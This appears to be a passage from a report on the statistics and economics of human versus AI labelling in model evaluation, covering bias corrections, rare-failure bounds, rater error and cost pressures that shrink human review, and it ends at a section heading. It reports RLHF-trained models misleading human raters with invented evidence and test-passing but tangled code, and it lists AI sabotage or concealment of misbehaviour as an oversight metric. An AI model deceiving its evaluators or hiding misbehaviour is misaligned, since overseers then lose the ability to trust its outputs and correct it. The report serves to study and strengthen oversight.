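Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for every model, because an AI rater can be lenient towards one model and strict towards another. An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, seems to avoid this cost. The developer measures once how often the AI rater approves good responses (its sensitivity) and rejects bad ones (its specificity), and applies this formula to each new model:

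true share = (share the AI rater approves + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lenient rater at the start of this section, which approved 66% of responses, the formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 60%, the correct answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the formula stays correct when the new model is better or worse than the one whose responses people labelled, as long as the rater's two error rates stay the same. The correction from prediction-powered inference would be wrong in that case.

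The older formula is less precise, however. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven AI raters, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena votes. With all seven, the corrected estimate varied more than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to help. The formula partly explains the poor result on Chatbot Arena. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the older formula.

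An AI rater's error rates can also differ between the models it rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both AI raters in the study were much worse at recognizing its right and wrong answers than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's lead, Mistral Large as rater | Gemma's lead, Gemma 4 31B as rater |
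|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw AI ratings | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Older formula, one set of human labels for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Reusing the labels made the estimate worse than no correction, and the confidence intervals ruled out Gemma being ahead. Using separate labels doubled the labelling cost and gave the right winner, but exaggerated its lead. To know whether reuse is safe, a developer has to measure the AI rater's error rates on each model, which uses up much of the saving.

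Raw AI ratings can also reverse a whole ranking. Suppose a developer uses one model's answers to yes-or-no questions as the answer key for several better models, and each of these answers correctly every question the first model did. They differ from the key only where the key is wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for the ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking still changed a lot.

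*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar correction to combine human and AI judgments for leaderboards that rank many models from comparisons. It also derives a rule for choosing which comparisons people should label on a limited budget.

### Planning a check

A developer can start by having people and the AI rater both grade about 200 randomly chosen responses. These labels also count towards the final estimate, but they give only a rough idea of the saving. If the measured agreement is 80%, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 75% to 85%. With yes-or-no ratings in the $5 example, the saving would then be anywhere from nothing to 30%.

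Choosing the wrong labelling rate reduces the savings much less. If the developer has people label 20% of responses and agreement turns out to be 90%, it saves 45% instead of 50%. If people label 8% and agreement turns out to be 80%, it saves 8% instead of 12%. A developer unsure how high agreement will be can therefore choose a rate between 8% and 20% and focus on calibrating the AI rater, which made a bigger difference in the examples.

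Labelling some categories of response more often than others also tends to save little. Kim finds that it reduces human reviews by up to 12.9% when AI ratings are excellent in one category and nearly useless in another, but by barely 2% when the gap is moderate. Dividing the reviews poorly can add more reviews than a good division saves. In one of Kim's examples, the best division between two categories requires 94 human reviews, while concentrating on the category the AI rater already handles well requires 195 for the same precision.

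Whether to use an AI rater often depends on the size of the test. Setting one up costs $4,000 in the earlier example, more than the entire $3,125 bill for human labels at a standard error of 2 points. At a standard error of half a point, human labels alone would cost $50,000, and the AI rater would save about $5,900 at 80% agreement or $24,800 at 90%, before setup costs. A developer that already has an AI rater from training avoids most of the setup cost, but should still measure agreement again for each new model.

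## Labels for rare failures and for answers people judge badly

Average accuracy counts every error equally, so it is a poor guide to which labels to buy when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 50,000 contain minor errors that cost $1 each and another 100 contain severe errors that cost $10,000 each. The severe errors are 0.2% of all errors but cause 95% of the harm. Labels that help the developer remove half the minor errors would cut the error rate from 5% to 2.5% and prevent $25,000 of harm, while labels that help remove half the severe errors would prevent $500,000 of harm but barely change the error rate.

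Labeling a random sample of answers rarely uncovers the severe errors. A sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 50 minor errors but have only a 10% chance of including a severe one.

Models with similarly high average accuracy can also have very different failure rates. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested small models on variations of school maths problems. On one type of problem, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other (0.061% against 0.025%). A tester using random samples would need about 53,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

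### The rule of three

Suppose a fraction p of a model's outputs are failures. If people label n outputs at random, the chance that they find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the developer can rule out a failure rate above 1% after 300 labels without a failure. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels, or $150,000 at $5 each. Ruling out a rate above 1 in a million costs about $15 million.

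Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that no trial participant experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it.

A model's true failure rate must be well below the limit for the model to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, a sample of 30,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no failures. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a developer allowing for one failure needs about 47,000 labels. The developer should choose the sample size in advance, because adding labels until the result looks good weakens the guarantee.

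The bound also applies only to the kind of use that was sampled. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A test that collects one answer to each prompt on a fixed list can therefore miss failures that would appear in wide use.

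### Finding failures with an AI screen

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures. An AI screen flags 10,000 outputs, including 90 of the failures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Failures | 90 | 10 |
| Chance that one label finds a failure | 1 in 111 | 1 in 99,000 |
| Cost per failure found, at $5 a label | $556 | $495,000 |

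A label on a flagged output is about 890 times as likely to find a failure. The developer can label every flagged output for $50,000 and find all 90 failures. If each repair prevents $10,000 of harm, repairing all 90 prevents $900,000 of harm.

However, the developer doesn't know that ten failures remain, and more labels on flagged outputs can't reveal them. The developer has to label a random sample of the unflagged outputs and apply the rule of three. The table shows what it could conclude if the sample contained no failures.

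| Unflagged outputs labelled | Cost | Most failures the screen could have missed | Lowest share it could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $15,000 | 990 | 8% |
| 30,000 | $150,000 | 99 | 48% |
| 99,000 | $495,000 | 30 | 75% |

The screen greatly reduces the number of labels needed to find failures. But ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 among the unflagged outputs still takes 30,000 labels, the same number as for the full million.

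Finding failures and certifying their absence therefore need separate budgets. To find failures it can repair, the developer should label the most suspicious outputs first and stop when finding another failure would cost more than the harm it prevents. Labels for certification are worth buying only if a bad result would delay or change the release. They need their own budget because a planner who ranked all labels by the failures they find would never spend anything on the unflagged outputs, which certification has to cover.

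The failures a screen misses may all be of one kind. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Adding screens can therefore catch many more failures but still miss some of one kind. It also produces more flags for people to check, and Litvak did not measure how many flags were false alarms.

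A developer can test a screen cheaply by planting known failures, because no one has to label thousands of unflagged outputs. If the screen catches 90 of 100 planted failures, the measured catch rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points. But the test covers only the kinds of failure the developer thought to plant, so it can't replace the random sample.

### Sampling where failures are likely

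A developer can sometimes estimate a rare failure rate from far fewer samples by drawing more of them where failures are likely. Kim and colleagues found that models' failures on their maths problems clustered around particular details. For example, about 82% of one model's failures on a problem about juggling balls occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

Their method starts with random problems, then raises the probability of choosing details that appeared in the failures, and repeats. It also keeps drawing some problems at random. Weights correct for the uneven sampling, as they did when people labelled hard responses more often. A failure that the method was 50 times as likely to draw as random sampling counts as one fiftieth of a failure. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many answers to reach the same precision. In another case, it needed less than four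 times as many.

These savings may not carry over to open-ended conversations, because the maths problems had a known list of details to vary and answers that a computer could check. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead use signals inside the language model to identify partly written responses that seem likely to fail, and draw more samples from those. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that the ideal sampling rule would require knowing the labels in advance. If the signal misses one kind of failure, the sample will contain few examples of it, and the estimate may look more certain than it is.

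### When people approve wrong answers

All these calculations assume that people recognise a failure when they see one. On difficult tasks they often don't.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators read the model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. For the reading task, the researchers trained the model using a reward model fitted either to judgments of similar arguments or to general chatbot preferences.

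| Task and reward | Wrong answers people approved, before RLHF | After RLHF | All judgments that were wrong, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but the share of their answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The reading models invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tried. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time. Training on such labels would teach a reward model to prefer wrong answers, and taking a majority vote would only make the errors more consistent.

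Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original study's code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed for a correct answer. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward arguments only for how plausible they sounded.

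Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two rows.

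The original study is still good evidence that people can approve most of the wrong answers they see when the arguments are persuasive. But it probably exaggerates how much a well-designed RLHF process would worsen this problem. Before paying for better raters, a developer should check that the language model and the reward model both have enough information to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

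### More time, experts or AI help

Evaluators in the reading task had too little time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which would take 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The people who produced the dataset's answer key had no time limit. After RLHF with the general reward model, the evaluators' accuracy was 51.8%. If allowing 20 minutes per question raised that to 90%, then by the earlier (2q − 1)² rule each slow label would be worth almost 500 quick ones and cost about seven times as much.

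Higher pay alone is unlikely to improve accuracy. Evaluators earned $3 for each correct reading judgment, equivalent to $60 an hour. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told some participants about a £6 bonus for questioning an AI model effectively and found no significant effect on accuracy.

Giving raters more time can also backfire when they lack the background to judge what they find. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

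AI help has to make people more accurate than the AI model is alone. In the bonus experiment, participants spent about seven minutes on each question about law, medicine or the invented language Lojban. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the AI model. If they had copied the model's original answers, they would have been right 75% of the time. Participants who first read AI-written arguments for both answers reached 73% and were better at spotting the model's mistakes.

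*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that fact-checking was more accurate when people judged only the sentences where the AI rater was unsure. Across 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and a majority of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

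The researchers then tested different kinds of AI help. Showing raters search results and quotations raised the majority's accuracy on the 280 sentences to 84.5% and overall accuracy to 91.3%. Adding the AI rater's verdict and reasoning helped when the verdict was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong. A developer should therefore show raters the search results and quotations without the AI's verdict.

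With practice, raters working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set by a later round, and the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing these more experienced raters the AI rater's verdicts, reasoning and confidence made them worse.

Experts can need help as much as crowd raters do. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. The experts were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims, most of which the researchers had altered to make them false. In three further rounds, AI agents challenged the recorded answers with evidence, and the experts decided which side had the stronger case. Accuracy rose to 90.9%.

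The experts who were right at first usually resisted bad advice. But when an expert and the AI agent both started out wrong, the expert never corrected the mistake. Some of the gain may also have come from spending more time on the claims.

Another form of help is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts judged claims about unfamiliar technologies. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while a single AI adviser arguing for one side produced no gain. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. However, five leading AI models were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. They may have learned the facts in training, so this advantage could disappear on questions that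 no model can answer reliably.

The table shows the estimated cost of each remedy, assuming $20 an hour for crowd raters and $90 for experts. The debate figure is based on 2.5 minutes to read 600 words, and the expert figure is based on 400 hours divided across 944 claims.

| Remedy | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Added cost per item | Cost per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, one rater (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% | $0.83 | $5 |
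| Practice and slower work, one rater (Jain and colleagues) | 75.1% | 82.7% | $0.74 | $10 |
| AI search results and quotations, five or six raters (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% | 84.5% | $3.06 | $23 |
| Experts reviewing AI challenges (Huang and colleagues) | 60.8% | 90.9% | $17 | $55 |

The tasks differed so much that only large differences in cost are meaningful. Debate, the cheapest remedy, leaves judges wrong 42% of the time. By the (2q − 1)² rule, matching one reviewed expert label would take about 29 labels from debate judges, and more if a persuasive false argument misled many of them at once. Practice looks like the best starting point for crowd raters because it costs little and leaves them fairly accurate.

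These results may also get worse as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight methods by Engels and colleagues. Debate was the most successful, but all four methods worked less well as the supervised model became stronger.

Rater error also makes it more expensive to show that failures are rare. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct assessments. If raters catch a share s of the failures they see and find none in a sample of n, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 / (s × n). At a 44% catch rate, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 68,000 labels and costs $341,000, compared with $150,000 for perfect raters. Raters with the 10% false alarm rate would also raise about 6,800 false alarms. Having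 an expert clear each one for $15 would add $102,000. Help that doubled the catch rate would halve the number of labels needed, so it would be worth buying at up to twice the price per label.

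## How cost pressure can reduce human review

A developer that values labels correctly buys fewer only when it needs fewer. But human review can also shrink because AI ratings get cheaper while people's time does not, models produce more than reviewers can check, the developer doesn't pay for all the harm its mistakes cause, or reviewers lose the skills they need. These pressures often act together, and some make their own effects hard to detect.

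### Cheaper AI ratings

In the earlier test with $5 human labels, $0.05 AI ratings and 80% agreement, the formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues had people label 20% of responses. Suppose the price of an AI rating falls a hundredfold, to $0.0005, and nothing else changes:

π = √(0.0001 × 0.20 / 0.05) = 2%

The table shows what the developer needs at each price for a standard error of 2 percentage points.

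| | AI rating at $0.05 | AI rating at $0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Share people label | 20% | 2% |
| AI ratings | 2,625 | 25,125 |
| Human labels | 525 | 503 |
| Total cost | $2,756 | $2,525 |

The human share falls by nine tenths because the developer buys almost ten times as many AI ratings, while the number of human labels falls by only 4%. Even if AI ratings were free and unlimited, the test would need 500 human labels, because the developer can measure the AI rater's errors only with human labels.

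A falling human share is therefore weak evidence that oversight is getting worse. The risk is that a team adopts the smaller share without enlarging the test. Labelling 2% of the original 2,625 responses would produce only 53 human labels and raise the standard error from 2 to 6.2 points.

AI ratings can't save money if the AI rater disagrees with people too often, no matter how cheap the ratings become. The real cost can also exceed the calculated cost. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when a correction needs examples of both correct and incorrect answers, the developer may have to screen many responses to find enough of each.

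### More output, the same reviewers

Reviewers can measure the average quality of a model's output from a random sample, however much the model produces. But they run short of time when they are supposed to approve every item, such as each change a coding agent makes to a program.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for this case, which applies when reviewers can't keep up:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × H / (h × G)

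The share of checking that gets done depends on how much of it software can do, how many hours reviewers have, how much human time each item needs and how many items there are. If software does 20% of the checking and reviewers can cover half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If output doubles and reviewers' total hours stay the same, they can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40%.

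Total harm can rise even as models improve, if the number of cases grows faster than the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. If it used to approve 20 harmful applications out of 1,000, it now approves 30 out of 3,000, an increase of 50%.

Rare errors are also harder to catch, because human inspectors miss a larger share of the things they seldom see. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. A company may therefore have to pay more for each review as errors become rarer and review seems less necessary.

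Companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for people to check the results, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), so the backlog shifts from writing code to reviewing it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

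### When other people bear the harm

In the earlier example of an AI screen, each of the 90 flagged failures cost $556 in labels to find, and repairing each one prevented $10,000 of harm.

Suppose the company bears only 5% of that harm, through refunds and lost customers, while users bear the rest. Each repair then saves the company $500, less than the $556 it costs to find the failure, so the company buys no labels and all $900,000 of harm occurs. A small change in liability can reverse that decision. If the company bore 6% of the harm, each repair would save it $600, and it would label every flagged output.

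In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) study a market in which each company chooses how much to spend on checking AI work. The company pays the full cost of checking but bears only a fraction of the harm from unchecked work. It therefore checks less than would be best for society, and if it bears none of the harm, it stops checking. Checking also produces tools and safety knowledge that competitors can use for free, which further weakens the incentive to check. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, among other measures, to make companies bear more of the harm.

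### A model with two cost curves

The larger model in the same paper compares how much it costs to automate a task with how much it costs to verify the result:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here, i is how hard the task is to automate, K combines computing power and accumulated knowledge, w is the wage, t is how long an error takes to show, and S is the reviewer's experience. Companies automate a task when automation costs less than the wage. They verify the result when verification costs less than a fixed budget, B.

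| | Verification within budget | Verification over budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI cheaper than a person | AI does the work and people verify it | AI does the work and nobody verifies it |
| AI more expensive than a person | People do work that others can verify | People do work that others can't affordably verify |

Suppose a person does a task for $80, while AI would cost $100. Errors take two hours to appear, and the reviewer has 4 units of experience. Verification costs $80 × 2 / 4 = $40, which is within the company's $60 verification budget. If K doubles, AI costs $50 and the company automates the task. If the reviewer's experience then halves, verification costs $80, which is over budget, so the company stops paying for it. The task has moved from the bottom left of the table to the top right.

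Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting risk as:

unverified, misaligned work = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

L is the amount of AI work, s is the share that people can afford to verify, and τ measures how closely the AI follows human intentions, with 1 being perfect. Suppose τ is 0.9 and, as in the formula for overloaded reviewers, s falls from 60% to 40% as L doubles from 1 million to 2 million items. The risky work then triples from 40,000 items to 120,000.

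In the model, experience falls when automation takes over work, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it. Its long-run level is the share of time people spend working and practising, divided by the yearly rate at which skill fades. If people spend 0.4 of their time working and 0.1 practising, and skill fades at 10% a year, experience settles at 5. If automation cuts the working share to 0.1, experience eventually falls to 2, and verification costs 2.5 times as much. The decline is slow enough to overlook, with experience still at about 3.1 after ten years.

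Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI as evidence that this has begun. They also point out that experts who grade and correct AI output produce the training data that lets AI take over more of their work.

The model's main conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. Its core version takes the wage and the verification budget as given, and assumes that people do less of the work as AI becomes able to do more. Experience then falls and verification costs rise almost by definition. But in one extension, wages grow faster than experience, so more experienced reviewers cost more per verified task. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, doubling experience raises the cost per verified task by 41%. Losing experienced reviewers would then make verification cheaper, which is the opposite of the core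 result.

Catalini and colleagues also assume that using AI to check AI greatly speeds up the loss of alignment, because the two systems share blind spots. The earlier results from Tencent's AI rater showed that shared errors do occur, but Catalini's model includes no estimate of how large their effect is. A random sample of human labels can also correct for an AI rater's errors, even when the AI it judges makes the same ones.

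Catalini and colleagues also simplify by assuming that a company either verifies a task or doesn't. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker can choose how deeply to check, and each further step costs more because obvious errors are the easiest to find. With one of its example cost curves, s + s²/2, catching half the errors costs 42% as much as catching them all. A company with this curve would respond to cost pressure by checking less thoroughly long before it stopped checking. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to turn to sampling and triage, but leave the full mathematics of their extensions to a later version. Their model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting how much human review will remain.

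### How reviewers lose practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little direction.

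Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents trusted that an agent would follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its answer before forming their own. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

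Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could create a feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary is fluent and confident. If the developer counts that approval as success, training favours summaries that are easy to skim, and the next reviewer has even less reason to look closely.

They reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they point out, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Better explanations may not be enough either, because people rarely read them closely and can trust a wrong answer more when it comes with an explanation.

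Their paper makes a good case that the risk is real but doesn't measure how quickly labels get worse. Much of the evidence comes from people using AI for their own work, and some of it is self-reported. Paid raters may do better. In the earlier Google DeepMind fact-checking study, practice improved raters' accuracy, but later seeing the AI's verdicts reduced it, so seeing the AI's answer may harm accuracy more than reviewing its work does.

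Copying the AI's answer also makes the AI rater look better than it is. Suppose the rater would agree with careful reviewers 80% of the time, but reviewers copy its verdict on three quarters of the items and judge only the rest for themselves. The measured agreement is then:

0.75 + 0.25 × 80% = 95%

A planner who sees this figure will conclude that fewer human labels are necessary.

### How a wrong estimate sustains itself

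With the original prices and a believed agreement rate of 95%, the average squared difference between the two ratings, M, is 0.05 instead of 0.20. The formula then has people label 5% of responses instead of 20%:

π = √(0.01 × 0.05 / 0.20) = 5%

For a standard error of 2 points, the team plans 3,000 AI ratings and 150 human labels, at a cost of $900. If the real agreement rate is 80%, the variance is much larger than the team believes:

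- Believed variance: (0.20 + 0.05 / 0.05) / 3,000 = 1.20 / 3,000
- Actual variance: (0.05 + 0.20 / 0.05) / 3,000 = 4.05 / 3,000

The actual variance is about 3.4 times what the team believes, and the standard error is 3.7 points. If the human labels are independent, the estimate is still right on average, but the team is too confident in it. If reviewers copy three quarters of the AI's verdicts, the correction removes only a quarter of the AI's bias, so the estimate is wrong even on average.

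When reviewers judge independently, 150 labels are enough to reveal the mistake, because the team would expect about eight disagreements with the AI rater and find about 30. The team would miss the problem only if it reused an old agreement rate without looking at the new labels.

The mistake is much harder to notice when people label few responses. Suppose the team tests 1,000 responses of one kind each month and people label 5% of them, or 50. If agreement falls from 95% to 80%, there is a 95% chance of six or more disagreements, enough to raise suspicion. If AI ratings are a hundred times cheaper, the formula has people label only 0.5%, or five responses. With true agreement at 80%, there is a 74% chance that those five contain no more than one disagreement, which looks normal for a rater that agrees 95% of the time.

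There is also a 33% chance of finding no disagreements. A team that took this result at face value would set M to zero. The formula would then give zero as the number of human labels to buy, so the team would collect no new evidence that could correct the estimate.

Overestimating the AI rater's agreement with humans is a more persistent error than underestimating it, because the team then buys too few human labels to discover the mistake. A team that underestimates agreement buys too many labels, and soon learns from them that the rater is better than it thought.

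### When fewer labels mean better oversight

Cutting the number of labels can improve oversight if the remaining ones are much better. Under the earlier (2q − 1)² rule, 10,000 labels from raters who are right 60% of the time carry as much information as 400 perfect labels, while 1,000 labels from reviewers who are right 90% of the time carry as much as 640. The larger set costs $6,700 at $0.67 per label. The smaller set costs $5,000 at $5 per label and provides 60% more information.

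Better tools can also show reviewers what they can safely skip. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tests AI tools for use in regulated companies. When a tool gave no sign of its confidence, people had to review all its output. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share they had to review to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 tests. Having the tool check its own work cut the share only slightly more, to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long and pushed errors above the tolerance.

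The same paper advises against planning review with hindsight, because estimates made knowing which outputs were wrong understated the review needed by a factor of about 2.7. If a replay on stored answers suggests that people need to review 10% of outputs, the real figure could be closer to 27%.

Money saved on routine labels can also make each remaining review easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with checking AI output when it took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were clearer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI systems keep detailed logs of their work and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. Automating routine research could also give people more time for oversight, but they might spend it making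 models more capable.

As with routing, though, an AI rater's confidence can't show that a cut was safe, because nobody checks its confident errors.

### Checks on a shrinking budget

The most important protection is a random audit sample whose size doesn't depend on the AI rater's apparent accuracy. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends that people periodically review a representative sample of all outputs, regardless of their automated scores. At $5 each, 300 labels cost $1,500. If the true agreement rate is 80%, a sample of that size estimates it to within about 4.5 percentage points. If the sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Reviewers should record their own verdicts before they see the AI's, which prevents copying and gives them regular practice at judging without AI help.

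The developer should measure agreement again whenever it changes the AI rater, the model being rated or the instructions. About 200 new labels, which cost $1,000, give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in agreement from 95% to 90%.

The minimum for human review should be a number of labels, not a percentage of responses. A 2% minimum requires only 20 labels in a test of 1,000 responses, too few to measure much, but 20,000 in a test of a million. The minimum should also use a cautious estimate of the agreement rate. For a standard error of 2 points, the test needs at least 500 human labels if agreement is 80%, but only 125 if it is 95%, so a minimum based on an inflated agreement rate offers little protection. Where a few kinds of failure cause most of the harm, each kind needs its own minimum.

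The developer should also keep a log of decisions that human labels changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the amount of code passing through human review doesn't show whether reviewers changed any verdict. For each release, the log can record what the developer would have done based on the AI ratings alone, what it did after seeing the human labels, and how the decision turned out.

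Human labels may still be worth buying even if they changed none of the last 20 release decisions, because the true rate of changes could be as high as 14%. At that rate, if each change avoided a $100,000 loss, the labels would be worth $14,000 per release, about five times the test's $2,756 cost.

An empty log can also mean that reviewers have stopped looking. To find out, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's output. If reviewers catch 90% of them, the AI rater is probably accurate, but if they catch only 30%, their approvals are poor evidence of accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who disagree with the AI less often as the work gets harder. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to meet the targets without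 reviewing more carefully.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 broader metrics for companies that use AI in their own AI research. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Five of the metrics are especially useful for detecting a decline in human review.

| Metric | What the company records | Warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
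| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplied the options, the analysis or a recommendation that people adopted | People approve decisions they no longer shape | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output | Output grows but review time doesn't | Time spent doesn't show how well people review |
| Defects by level of review | Errors in AI-generated work, how people reviewed it and when the errors came to light | More errors come to light after review | Some errors appear late or never |
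| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | More frequent or more severe attempts | Successful concealment goes uncounted |
| Permission lists | Actions AI may take without human approval | The list grows without evidence of better reliability | Actual practice may differ from the rules |

Chan and colleagues think the decision survey, time records and permission lists are the easiest to start with. Tracking defects takes the most work, but it measures the oversight gap most directly. The developer should randomly assign some outputs to light or thorough review. Otherwise people will examine the riskiest outputs most closely, and thorough review may appear to cause defects.

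Most of these metrics reveal a problem only after it has developed. The company that collects them may also have reasons to make its oversight look better than it is, so Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations help corroborate the results. They also recommend reading the metrics together. If AI plays a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects become more common, the company has a much stronger reason to restore human review than from either change alone.

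## What published records show about human involvement since 2017

The claim that people are playing a smaller part in alignment could refer to any of four quantities: the money developers spend on human data, the number of human labels, the human share of all labels, or the number of decisions that people's labels change. These can move in different directions. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 crowd comparisons at $1 each and uses no AI ratings. The next year it buys 20,000 expert labels at $10 each and adds 980,000 AI ratings. Its spending on human data doubles, the number of human labels falls by 80%, and the human share falls from 100% to 2%. The number of decisions changed by human labels could rise or fall, depending on what the developer used the labels for.

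### Label counts in training papers

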